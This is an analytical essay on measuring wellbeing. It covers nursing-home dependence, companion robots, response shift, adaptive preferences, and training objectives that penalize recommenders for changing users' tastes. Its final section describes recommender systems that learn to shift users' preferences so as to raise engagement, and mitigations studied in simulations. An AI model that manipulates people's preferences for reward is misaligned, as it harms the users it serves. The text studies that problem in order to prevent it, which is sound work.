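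Eighteen months later, the researchers reported that 15% of the first group had died, compared with 30% of the second. They then found a calculation error, and the correction, which Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*, reduced the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.73. In a two-sided test, that raises the probability of a difference this large arising by chance from about 0.2% to about 8%. Hall's conclusion that there was no true effect on mortality goes too far, because a result like this in 91 people is compatible with either a large benefit or none.

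The design is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers picked two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned one speech to each. With only one floor in each group, a kinder nurse or a flu outbreak on one floor could have produced the whole difference. The database also lists only 45 respondents. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports that a professor named Coyne counts the experiment among the flashy but flimsy psychology of the 1970s, and admits to having done some such work himself.

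Perlman and Peplau describe student visits that helped residents most when they could choose or predict them. Richard Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up after the visits stopped and reported in 1978 that the residents who had benefited had since declined sharply, while the others had stayed about the same. The groups were small, but the result suggests that lonely people who are lent a companion device for a six-month pilot may also decline after it is taken away.

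### Attention for needing help

The psychologist Margret Baltes studied how nursing homes produce dependence in ordinary daily care. Observers recorded what residents did and how the people nearby responded. Staff usually stepped in promptly when a resident waited for someone to do up a button or cut up a meal, but mostly took no notice when the resident managed alone. Baltes called the first pattern the dependency-support script and the second the independence-ignore script.

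Residents in these homes can become helpless without anyone wanting them to. A carer can do up Martin's cardigan in one minute, while waiting for him to do it takes eight. Helping him saves the carer seven minutes every morning and gives Martin a minute of company that he wouldn't have had if he had dressed himself. After a year, he may no longer be able to dress himself, but he would probably rate the help highly.

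Baltes saw acting dependent as partly a sensible way for residents to influence the people around them, since it gets them company, which is scarce in many homes. It can also save strength. A woman who lets someone else wash and dress her may have enough energy left to play cards in the afternoon, and she may prefer that to spending the morning dressing herself. Whether she actually gets to play is a good test of whether the help has narrowed her life.

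The pattern also seems possible to change. Baltes and colleagues later trained staff to encourage residents to do more for themselves, and residents' independent behaviour increased. A machine that fastens clothes, fetches things and gives reminders could encourage either dependence or independence. If its developers train it on immediate satisfaction, it will probably learn to do up a resident's cardigan rather than encourage the resident to do it.

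### Companion robots

PARO is a robotic baby seal that moves and makes noises when someone strokes it or speaks to it. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested it in a randomized trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Depending on the facility, residents got a working PARO, a PARO with its robotic features switched off, or their usual care. Those with a seal spent 15 minutes alone with it three times a week for ten weeks.

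On video, residents with the working robotic seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who got usual care. They also talked more and looked at the seal more than residents with the switched-off version. But the working seal had no clear advantage over the switched-off one in mood or agitation, and the three groups didn't differ on a standard agitation questionnaire.

This is good evidence that people with dementia can enjoy 15-minute sessions with a seal, but it gives little reason to spend much on the electronics if the aim is calm. The extra looking and talking might justify the cost for a home that wants residents to be more engaged.

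A smaller trial by Sandra Petersen and colleagues, also from 2017, compared PARO with usual care among 61 people in dementia units and found that the robot reduced stress, anxiety and the use of psychoactive drugs. If larger trials confirmed the reduction in drug use, it would be a strong argument for PARO, because a resident can put the robot seal down when she is tired of it, which she can't do with a sedative.

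The evidence for ElliQ is much weaker. This talking device starts conversations, suggests activities and helps its owner keep in touch with relatives. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving it to hundreds of older people in 2022. The following year, the office announced a 95% reduction in loneliness and said people used the device more than 30 times a day.

The 95% appears to be the share of users who said the device had helped with their loneliness, not the amount by which loneliness scores fell. The figure also depends on who answered. Suppose 100 people get a device, 40 put it in a cupboard within a few months, and 57 of the other 60 say that it helps. The success rate is then 95% among those who kept using it and 57% among everyone who received one. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have felt less lonely anyway, or after a weekly call from a volunteer.

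Thirty conversations a day show that people don't find the device boring. As with companion apps, only a randomized trial could show whether those conversations replace other company. The trial would have to count visits and phone calls for all participants, including those who stopped using the device.

### Sensors and locked doors

A locked door removes the option of leaving. Care homes lock doors for good reasons, since a resident who no longer understands traffic could walk out and die on the road. But the lock also keeps in the resident who only wants to sit in the garden, and because he can't get out, the incident record will make the lock look entirely successful.

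Sensors could make the lock less necessary. If a tag tells staff where Martin is, the home can leave the garden door open and send someone only when he heads for the street. The same tag could also alert staff every time he leaves his chair, so that someone comes and sits him down again. Whether the tag lets him do more or less depends on how staff respond to its alerts, which depends on how many staff there are and what their managers measure.

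A care home that tracked hours outdoors and minutes on foot as well as falls would notice if it had reduced falls by restricting residents. Staff could game the added measures too, for example by making reluctant residents walk round the garden. But it would be harder to improve all three measures at once by restricting people.

### Deception, company and control

Robert and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case against companion robots in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). They argue that a robot can be much of a companion only to someone who mistakenly believes it cares, so giving people a robot to produce that belief is deception. Even if the deception makes people happy, it goes against their interest in seeing their lives as they are. They also expect that care providers under financial pressure will replace staff with robots. Even a robot that cleans floors could do harm if the cleaner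 it replaced was the only person who stopped to chat.

Defenders can answer the first argument with one of the inspector general's cases. A Pennsylvania woman more than a hundred years old carried dolls around and talked happily about her babies, and her nursing home gave her antipsychotic drugs for it. It's hard to believe that correcting her, with drugs or in any other way, did her any good. The dolls had comforted her, and the home's own psychiatrist accepted that holding one wasn't a delusion that justified the drugs.

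That reply seems right for people with advanced dementia, but the woman chose her comfort herself, whereas a company that sells a robot has designed the illusion and profits from it. The reply also doesn't help with people who can still understand what the machine is, and who deserve to be told plainly. In the seal trial, the switched-off toy did about as well for mood as the switched-on one, which suggests that much of the comfort doesn't require an elaborate pretence.

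The argument about staff is harder to answer because it concerns what homes will do with the time that robots save. Martin benefits if a seal occupies him for fifteen minutes he would have spent staring at a wall. But if the home then cuts the carer who used to sit with him on Thursdays, he is probably worse off, and his agitation count may not show it.

Noel and Amanda Sharkey raise a further worry about control in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). A robot that turns off a forgotten cooker is useful. One that physically stops its owner from climbing on a chair may also prevent an accident, but it could easily lead to a machine that overrules her whenever it calculates a risk. Many people who took such risks at 40 without asking anyone would rather go on taking them at 85.

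The Sharkeys also accept that robots could give old people more independence, and Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson make this the centre of their argument in *Robot Caregivers* (2010). Someone who can get to the toilet with a machine's help doesn't have to wait for a nurse or ask her son. Many people find relying on others in this way more humiliating than relying on a device. For them, the alternative to the machine is a long wait for a hurried stranger, not the devoted companion that critics of care robots sometimes imply.

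### Smaller circles by choice

Old people often see fewer people than they used to, and many prefer it that way. The psychologist Laura Carstensen explains this with socioemotional selectivity theory. People who expect a long future put effort into new contacts who may be useful or interesting later, while people who expect a short one care more about how they feel now and spend their time with those they love.

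Carstensen (1992) analysed interviews conducted with 50 people over 34 years. From early adulthood onward, they saw less of acquaintances but stayed close to family or became closer. Tammy English and Carstensen (2014) found that people with a larger share of emotionally close contacts tended to feel better in daily life. Close contacts may improve mood, or cheerful people may find it easier to stay close to others. Still, the association counts against the assumption that a shrinking social circle always means something is wrong.

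The most useful evidence comes from experiments that change how much time people imagine they have. Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz (1999) asked people to choose between half an hour with a close relative, an interesting new acquaintance or the author of a book they had read. Older people tended to choose the relative, but this preference largely disappeared when they imagined that a medical advance would give them twenty more healthy years. Younger people who imagined that they were about to move far away chose more like older people. The preference changes when people's reasons change, so it isn't just a loss of ability or interest.

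When a system narrows a person's social circle, the pattern should differ from the one Carstensen describes, in which acquaintances go first and close relationships last. A device that takes up the easiest hours of the day might instead displace whoever calls most often, who may well be a daughter. Martin may be better off with a smaller circle if he drops an old colleague he never much liked. But Carstensen's theory gives no reason to think he chose well if he stops answering his daughter's calls because he is talking to the lamp.

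Timing would help too, because a device can't have caused pruning that began ten years before it arrived. Staff could also make company easy to accept, by offering a lift to the choir or dialling the number, and see how the resident responds. A resident who cheerfully turns down the lift and is still delighted when his daughter visits is probably pruning, while one who accepts at once had been going without company only because nobody offered it.

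## Telling a better life from lowered standards

If Martin's rating of his evenings goes from 5 to 7, the evenings may have improved, or he may have started rating them more generously. Health researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because people with life-threatening illnesses often report that their quality of life is stable or even improving. Sometimes they are right, which a doctor who looked only at the illness would miss.

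### How an answer can shift

Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, define response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation. It can come from a change in the person's standards, priorities or understanding of the question. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give an example of each. Someone rates a chronic backache 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable, then suffers the much worse pain of renal colic and rates the same backache 3. A person permanently disabled by a car crash may come to care more about good relationships than about physical ability. Someone who once thought of exhaustion as purely physical may, after going through depression, count it as part of mental health.

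These changes would mean different things for Martin. If his standards have dropped and nothing else has changed, he gives a 7 to evenings he enjoys no more than before. If he has come to care more about quiet than about company, he may enjoy them more. And if "a good evening" used to mean seeing somebody and now means an evening when nothing went wrong, his two ratings measure different things.

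### The then-test

The term "response shift" dates from a 1979 paper on education by Howard and colleagues, who had studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the programme had helped. Perhaps they had learned to notice their own dogmatism. Howard and colleagues proposed asking people at the end to rate their earlier selves again, a method that researchers now call the then-test.

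Suppose Martin rates his evenings 5 in January and 7 in June. In June, someone also asks him how good the January evenings were, as he sees it now.

| June rating of the January evenings | Gain by his June standards | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +4 | His standards have risen, and the ordinary gain of 2 is too small |
| 5 | +2 | His standards haven't changed |
| 7 | 0 | The whole gain may be a lower standard |

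In the last row, Martin thinks that his January evenings were as good as his evenings are now, and that he rated them more harshly at the time. But the then-test gives only the June Martin's view of both periods, u(c₀; p₁) and u(c₁; p₁) in the notation used earlier. It doesn't show what the January Martin would have thought of the June evenings.

The test also depends on his memory. People often infer how they used to feel from how they feel now and whether they think they have changed. If Martin believes he has always been fine on his own, he will give January a 7 because June is a 7, and his ratings won't show a real improvement. A patient who has just had expensive treatment may make the opposite mistake and remember the past as worse than it was. *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, a study of people who received new dentures, found that the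 treatment had a benefit if the patients' later view of their starting point was correct, but no benefit if their original answers were correct.

McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, tried to correct for errors in memory. They asked 101 older patients in a Brisbane hospital to rate their health from 0 to 100 on arrival and again on leaving, typically more than a month later. On leaving, the patients also gave a new rating of their health on arrival and tried to recall their original rating.

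| What patients rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Health on arrival, rated at the time | 63.2 |
| Health on leaving | 72.5 |
| Health on arrival, judged again on leaving | 45.7 |
| The answer they thought they had given on arrival | 47.5 |

The patients gained about 9 points by the ordinary calculation, but about 27 by their own later account. On a related health measure, the two calculations of change differed by a clinically meaningful amount for 84 of the 101 patients. After the correction for memory, that number fell to 8, and McPhail and Haines concluded that faulty recall explained much of the disagreement.

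The arithmetic gives a reason to doubt this. The corrected gain equals the ordinary gain plus the difference between the last two rows of the table. Patients gave nearly the same answer to both of those questions, so the corrected gain, 11, had to be close to the ordinary one. They may have done so because they misremembered their earlier answers, or because they didn't distinguish between how they had been and what they had said. In the second case, the correction removes real changes in standards along with mistakes of memory.

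Interviews suggest that people find the retrospective question hard. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which 24 cancer patients thought aloud as they answered questions before and after radiotherapy. Only 60 of their 162 retrospective answers referred to the right period and described it as the patient had at the time. One 78-year-old man, asked about the week before his radiotherapy, described his social life before he had cancer. The then-test also assumes that people use the same standards for two answers given in one sitting. For most of the mental steps the researchers examined, including choosing what to compare oneself with, they found more differences between those two answers than between the ones given weeks apart.

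Researchers have also asked people to rate the same written description of a stranger's life on two occasions, so that any change must come from the rater. This doesn't require people to remember their own past, but Martin might judge a stranger's evenings by different standards from his own. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods and found none that was best overall. Most of them also assume that people shift in roughly the same direction. If half of an app's users lower their standards and the other half raise them, the average may show no shift.

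Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies and found that 87% had detected at least one response shift. But only 16% of the thousands of tests in those studies detected one. With the then-test, the median shift was 0.22 standard deviations, which is small by medical standards but more than three times the improvement from six weeks without Facebook.

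Random assignment cancels out a drift in standards that affects everyone equally, but not one that the treatment itself causes, as happened with the lottery winners. A companion app that slowly lowered what its users expected from company would therefore appear in a trial to relieve loneliness.

### Four checks that don't rely on looking back

Someone could check Martin's ratings against counts of his visitors, hours of sleep and outings. If his rating has risen while all of these have fallen, that is a reason to look closer. But whoever picks the counts has to decide what belongs in a good life, and a contented hermit would score badly on most of them. The counts can also become misleading once somebody has a reason to improve them, as happened when nursing homes gave new diagnoses to residents on antipsychotics.

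A company could also switch the system off for a random group of users and measure how they do without it. When researchers did this with ChatGPT, the people who lost access became a little less lonely, which would have been hard to predict from their satisfaction with the product. The result is harder to interpret if people get worse. Suppose Martin's rating drops from 7 to 3 when his feed disappears. The feed may have been good for him, or it may have displaced so much else that he has nothing to go back to. Switching it off measures its effect on Martin as he is now, but not how it has already changed him. Randomly assigning people before any of them have used the product would come closer to measuring that change, but it takes longer, and companies seldom keep a popular product from part of the public for a year.

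Restoring a lost option is an easier test. If someone offers Martin a lift to the choir and he gladly accepts, he hadn't stopped wanting to sing. A refusal is much less informative. He may have lost interest for good reasons, he may be embarrassed about his voice after two years away, or his loss of interest may itself be the cause for concern. Paying him to attend for six weeks and then letting him choose would be a fairer test, but six weeks of singing can create a new taste for it, so his decision to stay wouldn't prove that his old taste had survived.

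The remaining check is whether the earlier Martin would have endorsed the change. Someone has to ask him beforehand, because afterwards only the later Martin can answer. But people predict their own reactions badly. Gilbert and Ebert's students, for example, wrongly expected that being allowed to swap a photograph would make no difference. Giving the earlier person a veto would also rule out changes that people resist but are later glad of, such as getting over a fear of rejection.

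Asking about the method instead of the result removes part of this difficulty. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Martin may not know whether he would enjoy a life without the choir, but he can still say whether he would mind an app making him less keen on the choir without telling him.

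These checks could all favour the system. Martin's standards haven't changed, he sleeps well, he turns down the lift, and he had said in advance that he didn't mind. Someone might still think he had lost something, and no further measurement would show whether that person was right.

### Wants that fit the options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable as his model in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Anyone who judges a policy by how many wants it satisfies will conclude that keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster thought such wants were a poor guide to what is fair, because the shortage itself had produced them.

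LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster was describing an unconscious process that relieves the pain of wanting something out of reach. He didn't claim that getting the thing would be good for the person. Deliberately deciding to want less is different from this process, and so is learning from experience. As a practical test, Elster suggested that a want can't be an adjustment to necessity if the person is free to act otherwise.

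The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was more concerned with the condition people end up in. One of his examples is a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, who were generally more deprived. A government that used those answers to allocate medical care would have given priority to the widowers.

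Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water and had little sense that anything was wrong until a government programme reached them. Nussbaum concludes that a just society needs a standard separate from what people happen to want. Her standard is a list of capabilities, meaning things that people should have a real chance to do or be, such as living in good health, having friends and playing. People don't have to use these capabilities. Someone who is fasting, for example, goes without food but could eat, while a starving person has no food to eat.

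Adapting is also often sensible. A violinist with a ruined hand who comes to love teaching has adjusted her wants to her options, and it would be strange to tell her that the love doesn't count. Ancient Stoics and Epicureans recommended wanting what one can get, and Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, partly defends preferences of this kind. Donald Bruckner goes further in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), arguing that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. The violinist knows why she stopped wanting a concert career and is at peace with it, while the fox in the fable might be embarrassed to learn why he decided the grapes were sour.

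Disability is the hardest case for anyone who discounts adapted wants. In interviews that Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published in 1999, 54% of people with serious and lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, more than most outsiders would have guessed. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) found evidence against one possible explanation, that disability changes how people use the rating scale. They gave handheld computers to 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people, and asked about their mood at random moments for a week. The patients were in about as good a mood as the healthy people, though both groups had expected dialysis patients to feel worse than they did.

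The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that dismissing disabled people's reports as adaptation assumes that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. People who have lived both with and without a disability also know more about how the two compare than the people who pity them. But adaptation isn't always complete. In large surveys that followed the same people for years, Richard Lucas (2007) found that life satisfaction fell after the onset of a long-term disability and recovered little on average.

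These findings are a good reason to believe people who say they are doing well after a loss, but they don't justify causing one. A man who rebuilds his life after a road accident may honestly rate it as highly as before, but the driver who hit him can't use that rating as a defence. A company whose feed displaces someone's choir is in something like the driver's position, and it also profits from the recovery.

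### If the score is all that matters

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. On their view, the missing choir harms Martin only if it makes his experience worse, for example through boredom or regret. Any other harm it does is to other people. This position is stronger than it first appears, because most other proposed goods, such as friendship and achievement, also tend to be enjoyable. That makes it hard to show that they have value apart from the pleasure they bring.

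In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They could seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and wouldn't know that none of it was happening. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something beyond a man-made world. If he was right, more than experience matters to us.

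Hedonists reply that people may refuse Nozick's machine for other reasons, such as distrusting it or preferring the life they have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they were already in the machine. When he told them nothing about life outside, nearly half chose to stay. Far more should have chosen to leave if reality mattered as much as Nozick supposed. But about half did choose to leave, and if only pleasure mattered, they had no reason to give up a pleasant life for an unknown one.

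Hedonists also have no more reason than anyone else to trust a score, because for them a rating of 7 matters only as evidence of how an evening felt. If Martin's standards have slipped but he enjoys his evenings exactly as much as before, nothing has improved for a hedonist.

### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's test concerns the person's own attitude to their wants. People have desires about which of their desires to act on, and he called these second-order desires. In a 1971 paper, he described two addicts with equally strong cravings. One acts against his own will, because he hates the craving and wishes he didn't act on it. The other doesn't, because he is glad to have the craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

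This fits many users of feeds. The phone users who set limits on their own apps wanted to scroll and wished they didn't want to. Brown builds on Frankfurt but adds a second requirement, that people understand themselves. A lawyer may not realize that she chose her career to please her parents until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Feeds can prompt such questions by showing people a way of life they had never considered. But feeds can also mislead people about themselves. If Martin sees nothing but chess for a year and doesn't know why, he may decide that he was never really musical.

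In voluntary self-binding, a person enforces a higher-order desire by deliberately narrowing their later options, because they expect to want the wrong thing. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Someone who locks their phone for the evening does the same kind of thing.

Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian shows that a person's earlier wishes shouldn't always override their later ones. The young man expects to inherit land and means to give it to the peasants, but he fears that age will make him selfish. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound to the man she had promised. But if the older man had learned that the plan would ruin the peasants,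 keeping the promise would be absurd. Self-binding is easiest to defend when it is brief, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, or when it can be undone with some effort.

### When the number becomes the goal

So far, a system has pursued Martin's rating on his behalf, but he could also start pursuing it himself. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who, on a long-planned holiday with friends, skipped the opera because it offered too few steps and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target on their Fitbits. They put steps ahead of friendship, probably without ever deciding that steps mattered more, because the step count was clearer than anything else they cared about.

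Nguyen's definition of value capture has three parts. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Something in their surroundings, often an institution, presents a simplified version of those values, usually a number. The person adopts that version unmodified, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. Someone who uses a step count as a rough guide, and checks every few months whether it is making them healthier or happier, isn't captured. In a subtler form of capture, people still describe their values in the old words but judge their success by the number. For example, an academic may sincerely profess a love of truth but measure their success in citations.

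People often choose value capture. They buy Fitbits and use language apps with points because the points get them to do things they had been putting off, and in that respect capture resembles self-binding. Nguyen accepts this benefit but denies that consent removes the drawbacks. Values work best when people can adjust them to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance on the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them gracefully. A person who adopts a metric unchanged can't make that kind of adjustment, because an institution needs the number to mean the same thing for everybody.

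Frankfurt's test doesn't detect this problem, because captured people may be energetic and wholehearted. Nguyen writes that they "are not divided against themselves; rather, they are simplified".

A wellbeing score could lead the people it measures to narrow their lives. Suppose an app asks Martin every night for a rating out of 10 and shows him a graph. He starts to want the graph to go up. His first evening at a chess club would probably be a 3, so he puts it off and stays in with a film he has never rated below 7. His ratings are honest and his average rises, even if the app never recommended anything.

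### One man and his feed

Suppose Martin is retired, in good health, and has spent two years watching a video feed that a company trained to maximize viewing time. He used to sing in a choir, play chess and see a friend on Tuesdays. Now he wants only what the feed supplies. He watches from supper until midnight and enjoys nearly all of it, and his mood, sampled at random moments, is better than it was before he started. The choir still meets and would have him back, but he is happy as he is.

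| View | Is something wrong? | A change in the story that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No, he enjoys his life more | Only his use of the scale had changed |
| Elster | Not sour grapes, since he was free to go on singing | The choir closed, and he then decided he had never liked it |
| Nussbaum | Not if he could really take up his old life again | His friends had drifted away, or he could no longer concentrate for an hour |
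| Bruckner | Not if he approves of his new wants | He felt cheated when he learned how he had come by them |
| Nozick | Yes, he watches other people do things | He used the videos to learn to build a boat |
| Frankfurt | No, he wants what he wants to want | He kept promising himself to stop at ten |
| Nguyen | Not value capture in the strict sense, since nobody gave him a number to pursue | He planned his evenings around the nightly rating |
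| Self-binding | No excuse for it here, since he never planned this | He took up the feed on purpose, to keep himself out of the pub |

Hedonism, Bruckner's view and Frankfurt's all assess Martin largely by his present state of mind, and all three tend to imply that little is wrong now. Halfway through the two years, when he still missed the choir and disliked himself for staying in, they would have implied that a good deal was wrong. Oddly, then, their criticism of the feed stops applying once it has finished changing him. A system that changed both what people want and what they want to want would do better on Frankfurt's test than one that changed only what they want.

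Looking at how Martin came by his wants avoids that result, but it can rule out too much. His mother may have taken him to choir without asking when he was eight, and kept taking him until he loved it. Franklin and colleagues cite the view that people should be able to understand why they have their preferences, which rules out hidden influence but allows learning and deliberate changes of character. Kanwal and Tran treat a person's reflective approval as one of several requirements, along with protection from manipulation and a sound basis in fact. Martin's mother could have explained what she was doing and why. The company could too, but its reason, that it wanted him to watch for longer, has little to do with him.

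Nussbaum's question probably matters most in practice, because the answer can change while Martin's contentment stays the same. The choir would take him back this year. In five years it may have folded, and the friend from Tuesdays may have stopped ringing. He would be as content as before, but he would have much less to go back to if the feed began to bore him.

Many real cases don't require a choice between philosophers. Somebody who scrolls until two, doesn't enjoy the last hour and would pay to be locked out is badly off by nearly every standard in the table. The philosophers disagree about people like this Martin, who is enjoying himself. Someone could tell him how the company trained the feed, play him a recording of the choir from the year he sang a solo, and ask again whether he would like a lift. If he listened politely and went back to his videos, Bruckner and Frankfurt would probably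 leave him alone. Nozick would still think he was missing something, and a hedonist would see no reason to have interrupted him.

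## Training objectives that penalize changing the person

The company behind Martin's feed rewarded the system for viewing time, and the reward didn't fall when he gave up the choir. A different training objective could penalize the system for changing him, or give it no reward for the extra viewing that results from changing him. Researchers have tried both ideas in simulations, but with either one they still have to decide which version of Martin the system should please.

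### Predicting how a recommender will change people

In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, a long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes. As a remedy, they argue that a company should estimate how a new recommender will change people before releasing it. Their method uses records platforms already keep of what people saw and what they picked.

The first step is to train a model on those records to predict each user's next choice. The model estimates the user's current tastes, then applies a fixed rule for how tastes lead to choices. If Martin used to pick chess and cooking equally often and now picks chess every time, the model will predict his choices well only if it infers that his tastes have changed. From thousands of such histories, it learns how tastes tend to change after different kinds of feed.

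The second step is to simulate the new recommender. It offers a selection, the model samples a likely choice, and that choice is added to the user's history as if the user had made it. Repeating this produces one possible future, and the researchers average many of these to get a forecast. An earlier feed may already have changed some users, so the researchers also estimate those users' original tastes from their later choices.

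The last step is to score every simulated choice. Write r(x; p) for how well item x suits tastes p. The penalized objective is to maximize the expected value of

Σ [ r(xₜ; pₜ) + ν₁ r(xₜ; p₀) + ν₂ r(xₜ; p′ₜ) ], summed over all steps t

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, pₜ is the user's tastes at that step, and p₀ is the user's initial tastes. p′ₜ is the tastes the user would have had by step t if the recommendations had been random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the second and third judgements count.

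The formula adds three scores, but it works as a penalty. With both weights at 1, as in the experiments, maximizing the sum is the same as maximizing engagement minus a third of the gap between engagement and each of the other two scores. The recommender can still change people, but its total score is lower if only the changed people like what it recommends.

### What the penalty achieved

The researchers trained long-horizon recommenders with and without the penalty. They also trained a penalized version entirely on simulated choices from the learned model, since a real company can't see its users' true tastes. The table shows how all three performed, measured by the simulated users' true tastes.

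| Standard for judging what users consumed | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty, trained on the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| Initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Tastes they would have had with a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

Judged by users' initial tastes, the recommender's output was worthless before the penalty and afterward scored higher than it did on engagement. Engagement fell by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though few platforms would. The results look better against the ordinary myopic recommender, which scored 5.71 on engagement and 1.99 by initial tastes. Compared with that, the penalized system loses 8% of the engagement and triples the value by initial tastes.

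The penalty may have overcorrected. Users would have enjoyed the penalized feed more with their original preferences than they did with their preferences at the time (6.21 against 5.28). The recommender was probably still catering to tastes that some users had begun to leave behind.

Adding the penalty to a myopic recommender helped less. Its score, judged by initial tastes, rose from 1.99 to 3.61. A myopic system considers one step at a time, so it can't plan around a shift that builds up over several steps, and Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

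The learned model also overestimated the unpenalized system, the recommender whose problems were most important to detect. It estimated that system's score by initial tastes at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked the penalized system higher, which is enough for choosing between the two, but a company using the estimate as a warning would have underestimated the problem.

These results come from simulated users in an environment the researchers designed so that changing users' tastes would be rewarded. The method also had favourable data. Half of the past records came from a recommender that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time, which is close to the random feed whose effects the model later had to estimate. Most platforms have far more data from systems that optimize for engagement.

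The rule linking tastes to choices is another weak point, because the researchers assumed it rather than learning it. When they gave the model a moderately wrong rule, its estimates were nearly as good, but a worse rule made them less accurate. A bad rule should also predict choices badly, which gives some warning, but this won't catch every mistake because different tastes can produce identical choices. If Martin always picks the top video, he may love chess or he may be too tired to scroll, and a model that doesn't account for tiredness will infer that he loves chess.

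### The random feed as a baseline

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a user with someone who knew about everything on offer and had full control over how their own tastes developed. Nobody has data on such a person, so they use random recommendations as the baseline, since these are at least not chosen to serve any goal.

A random feed is a debatable substitute. It still draws on the platform's catalogue, so if most of the catalogue is angry, the feed will be too. Martin's real alternative to the video feed was the choir, not a random selection of videos. A random feed also changes people. In the simulation, it led users' tastes toward a different peak from the one the trained recommenders favoured. The researchers call this drift "natural", which makes it sound better than anyone has shown it to be.

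Using initial tastes alone would avoid these problems but would penalize every change, including the ones people make for themselves. Carroll and colleagues don't want that, and they describe their mixture of three scores as a hedge.

Much of the moral judgement then lies in choosing the weights. A platform that set ν₁ and ν₂ to 0.01 could truthfully say that it penalizes preference shifts, even if the penalty had little effect. Publishing the value of each term separately would be more informative, much as *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* compares policies by how far they move people's opinions and how much they benefit people.

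### Keeping the gain out of the system's reach

Developers could instead try to train a system that has no incentive to change people. Krueger and colleagues stress that this differs from rewarding the system for keeping people the same. People should be free to change their minds in response to a good argument, and a system rewarded for keeping them the same might interfere.

The simplest version is myopic training, which counts only the user's next reaction. As earlier sections described, this doesn't fully prevent the system from changing the user. Clickbait is rewarded immediately, accurate recommendations can cause drift without the system planning it, and a process that picks the best of many myopic learners can favour the ones that changed their users. Myopic training also gives up whatever good might come from considering longer-term effects.

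Context swapping, the rotation of learners that Krueger and colleagues tested, addresses that selection problem. Suppose a company rotates four recommenders among four groups of users each week. If one recommender makes Martin's group more predictable, another gets the extra clicks the next week, and the first looks worse by comparison.

In the simple tests, the technique reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. But with only ten learners and very frequent selection, the learners still made the sacrifice up to 20% of the time. The technique worked poorly in the toy news service. The reasoning also requires that the copies don't affect one another, but real groups of users affect one another whenever they share a link.

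Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more precise way to hide the gain. They divide the world into ordinary parts and delicate ones, where it is hard to write a good reward and easy to do harm on purpose. Their example is political beliefs. There may be no proper ranking of people's politics to put into a reward function, and leaving politics out doesn't help if changing them still brings in clicks.

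Their objective gives the system credit for what its actions achieve, except for anything achieved by way of the delicate part. In symbols, the system maximizes

U(a, Z(ā))

where a is the action under consideration, ā is some default action, and Z(ā) is the course the delicate part would have taken after the default. The calculation uses the real action everywhere else.

Suppose the feed can show Martin either a recipe or a video about a feud between chess players. He has a 60% chance of clicking on the recipe and a 55% chance of clicking on the feud video. The feud video would also make him keener on chess, which would raise his chance of a click tomorrow from 50% to 90%.

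| Video shown today | Expected clicks, ordinary training | Expected clicks, path-specific training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess feud | 0.55 + 0.90 = 1.45 | 0.55 + 0.50 = 1.05 |
| Recipe | 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 | 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 |

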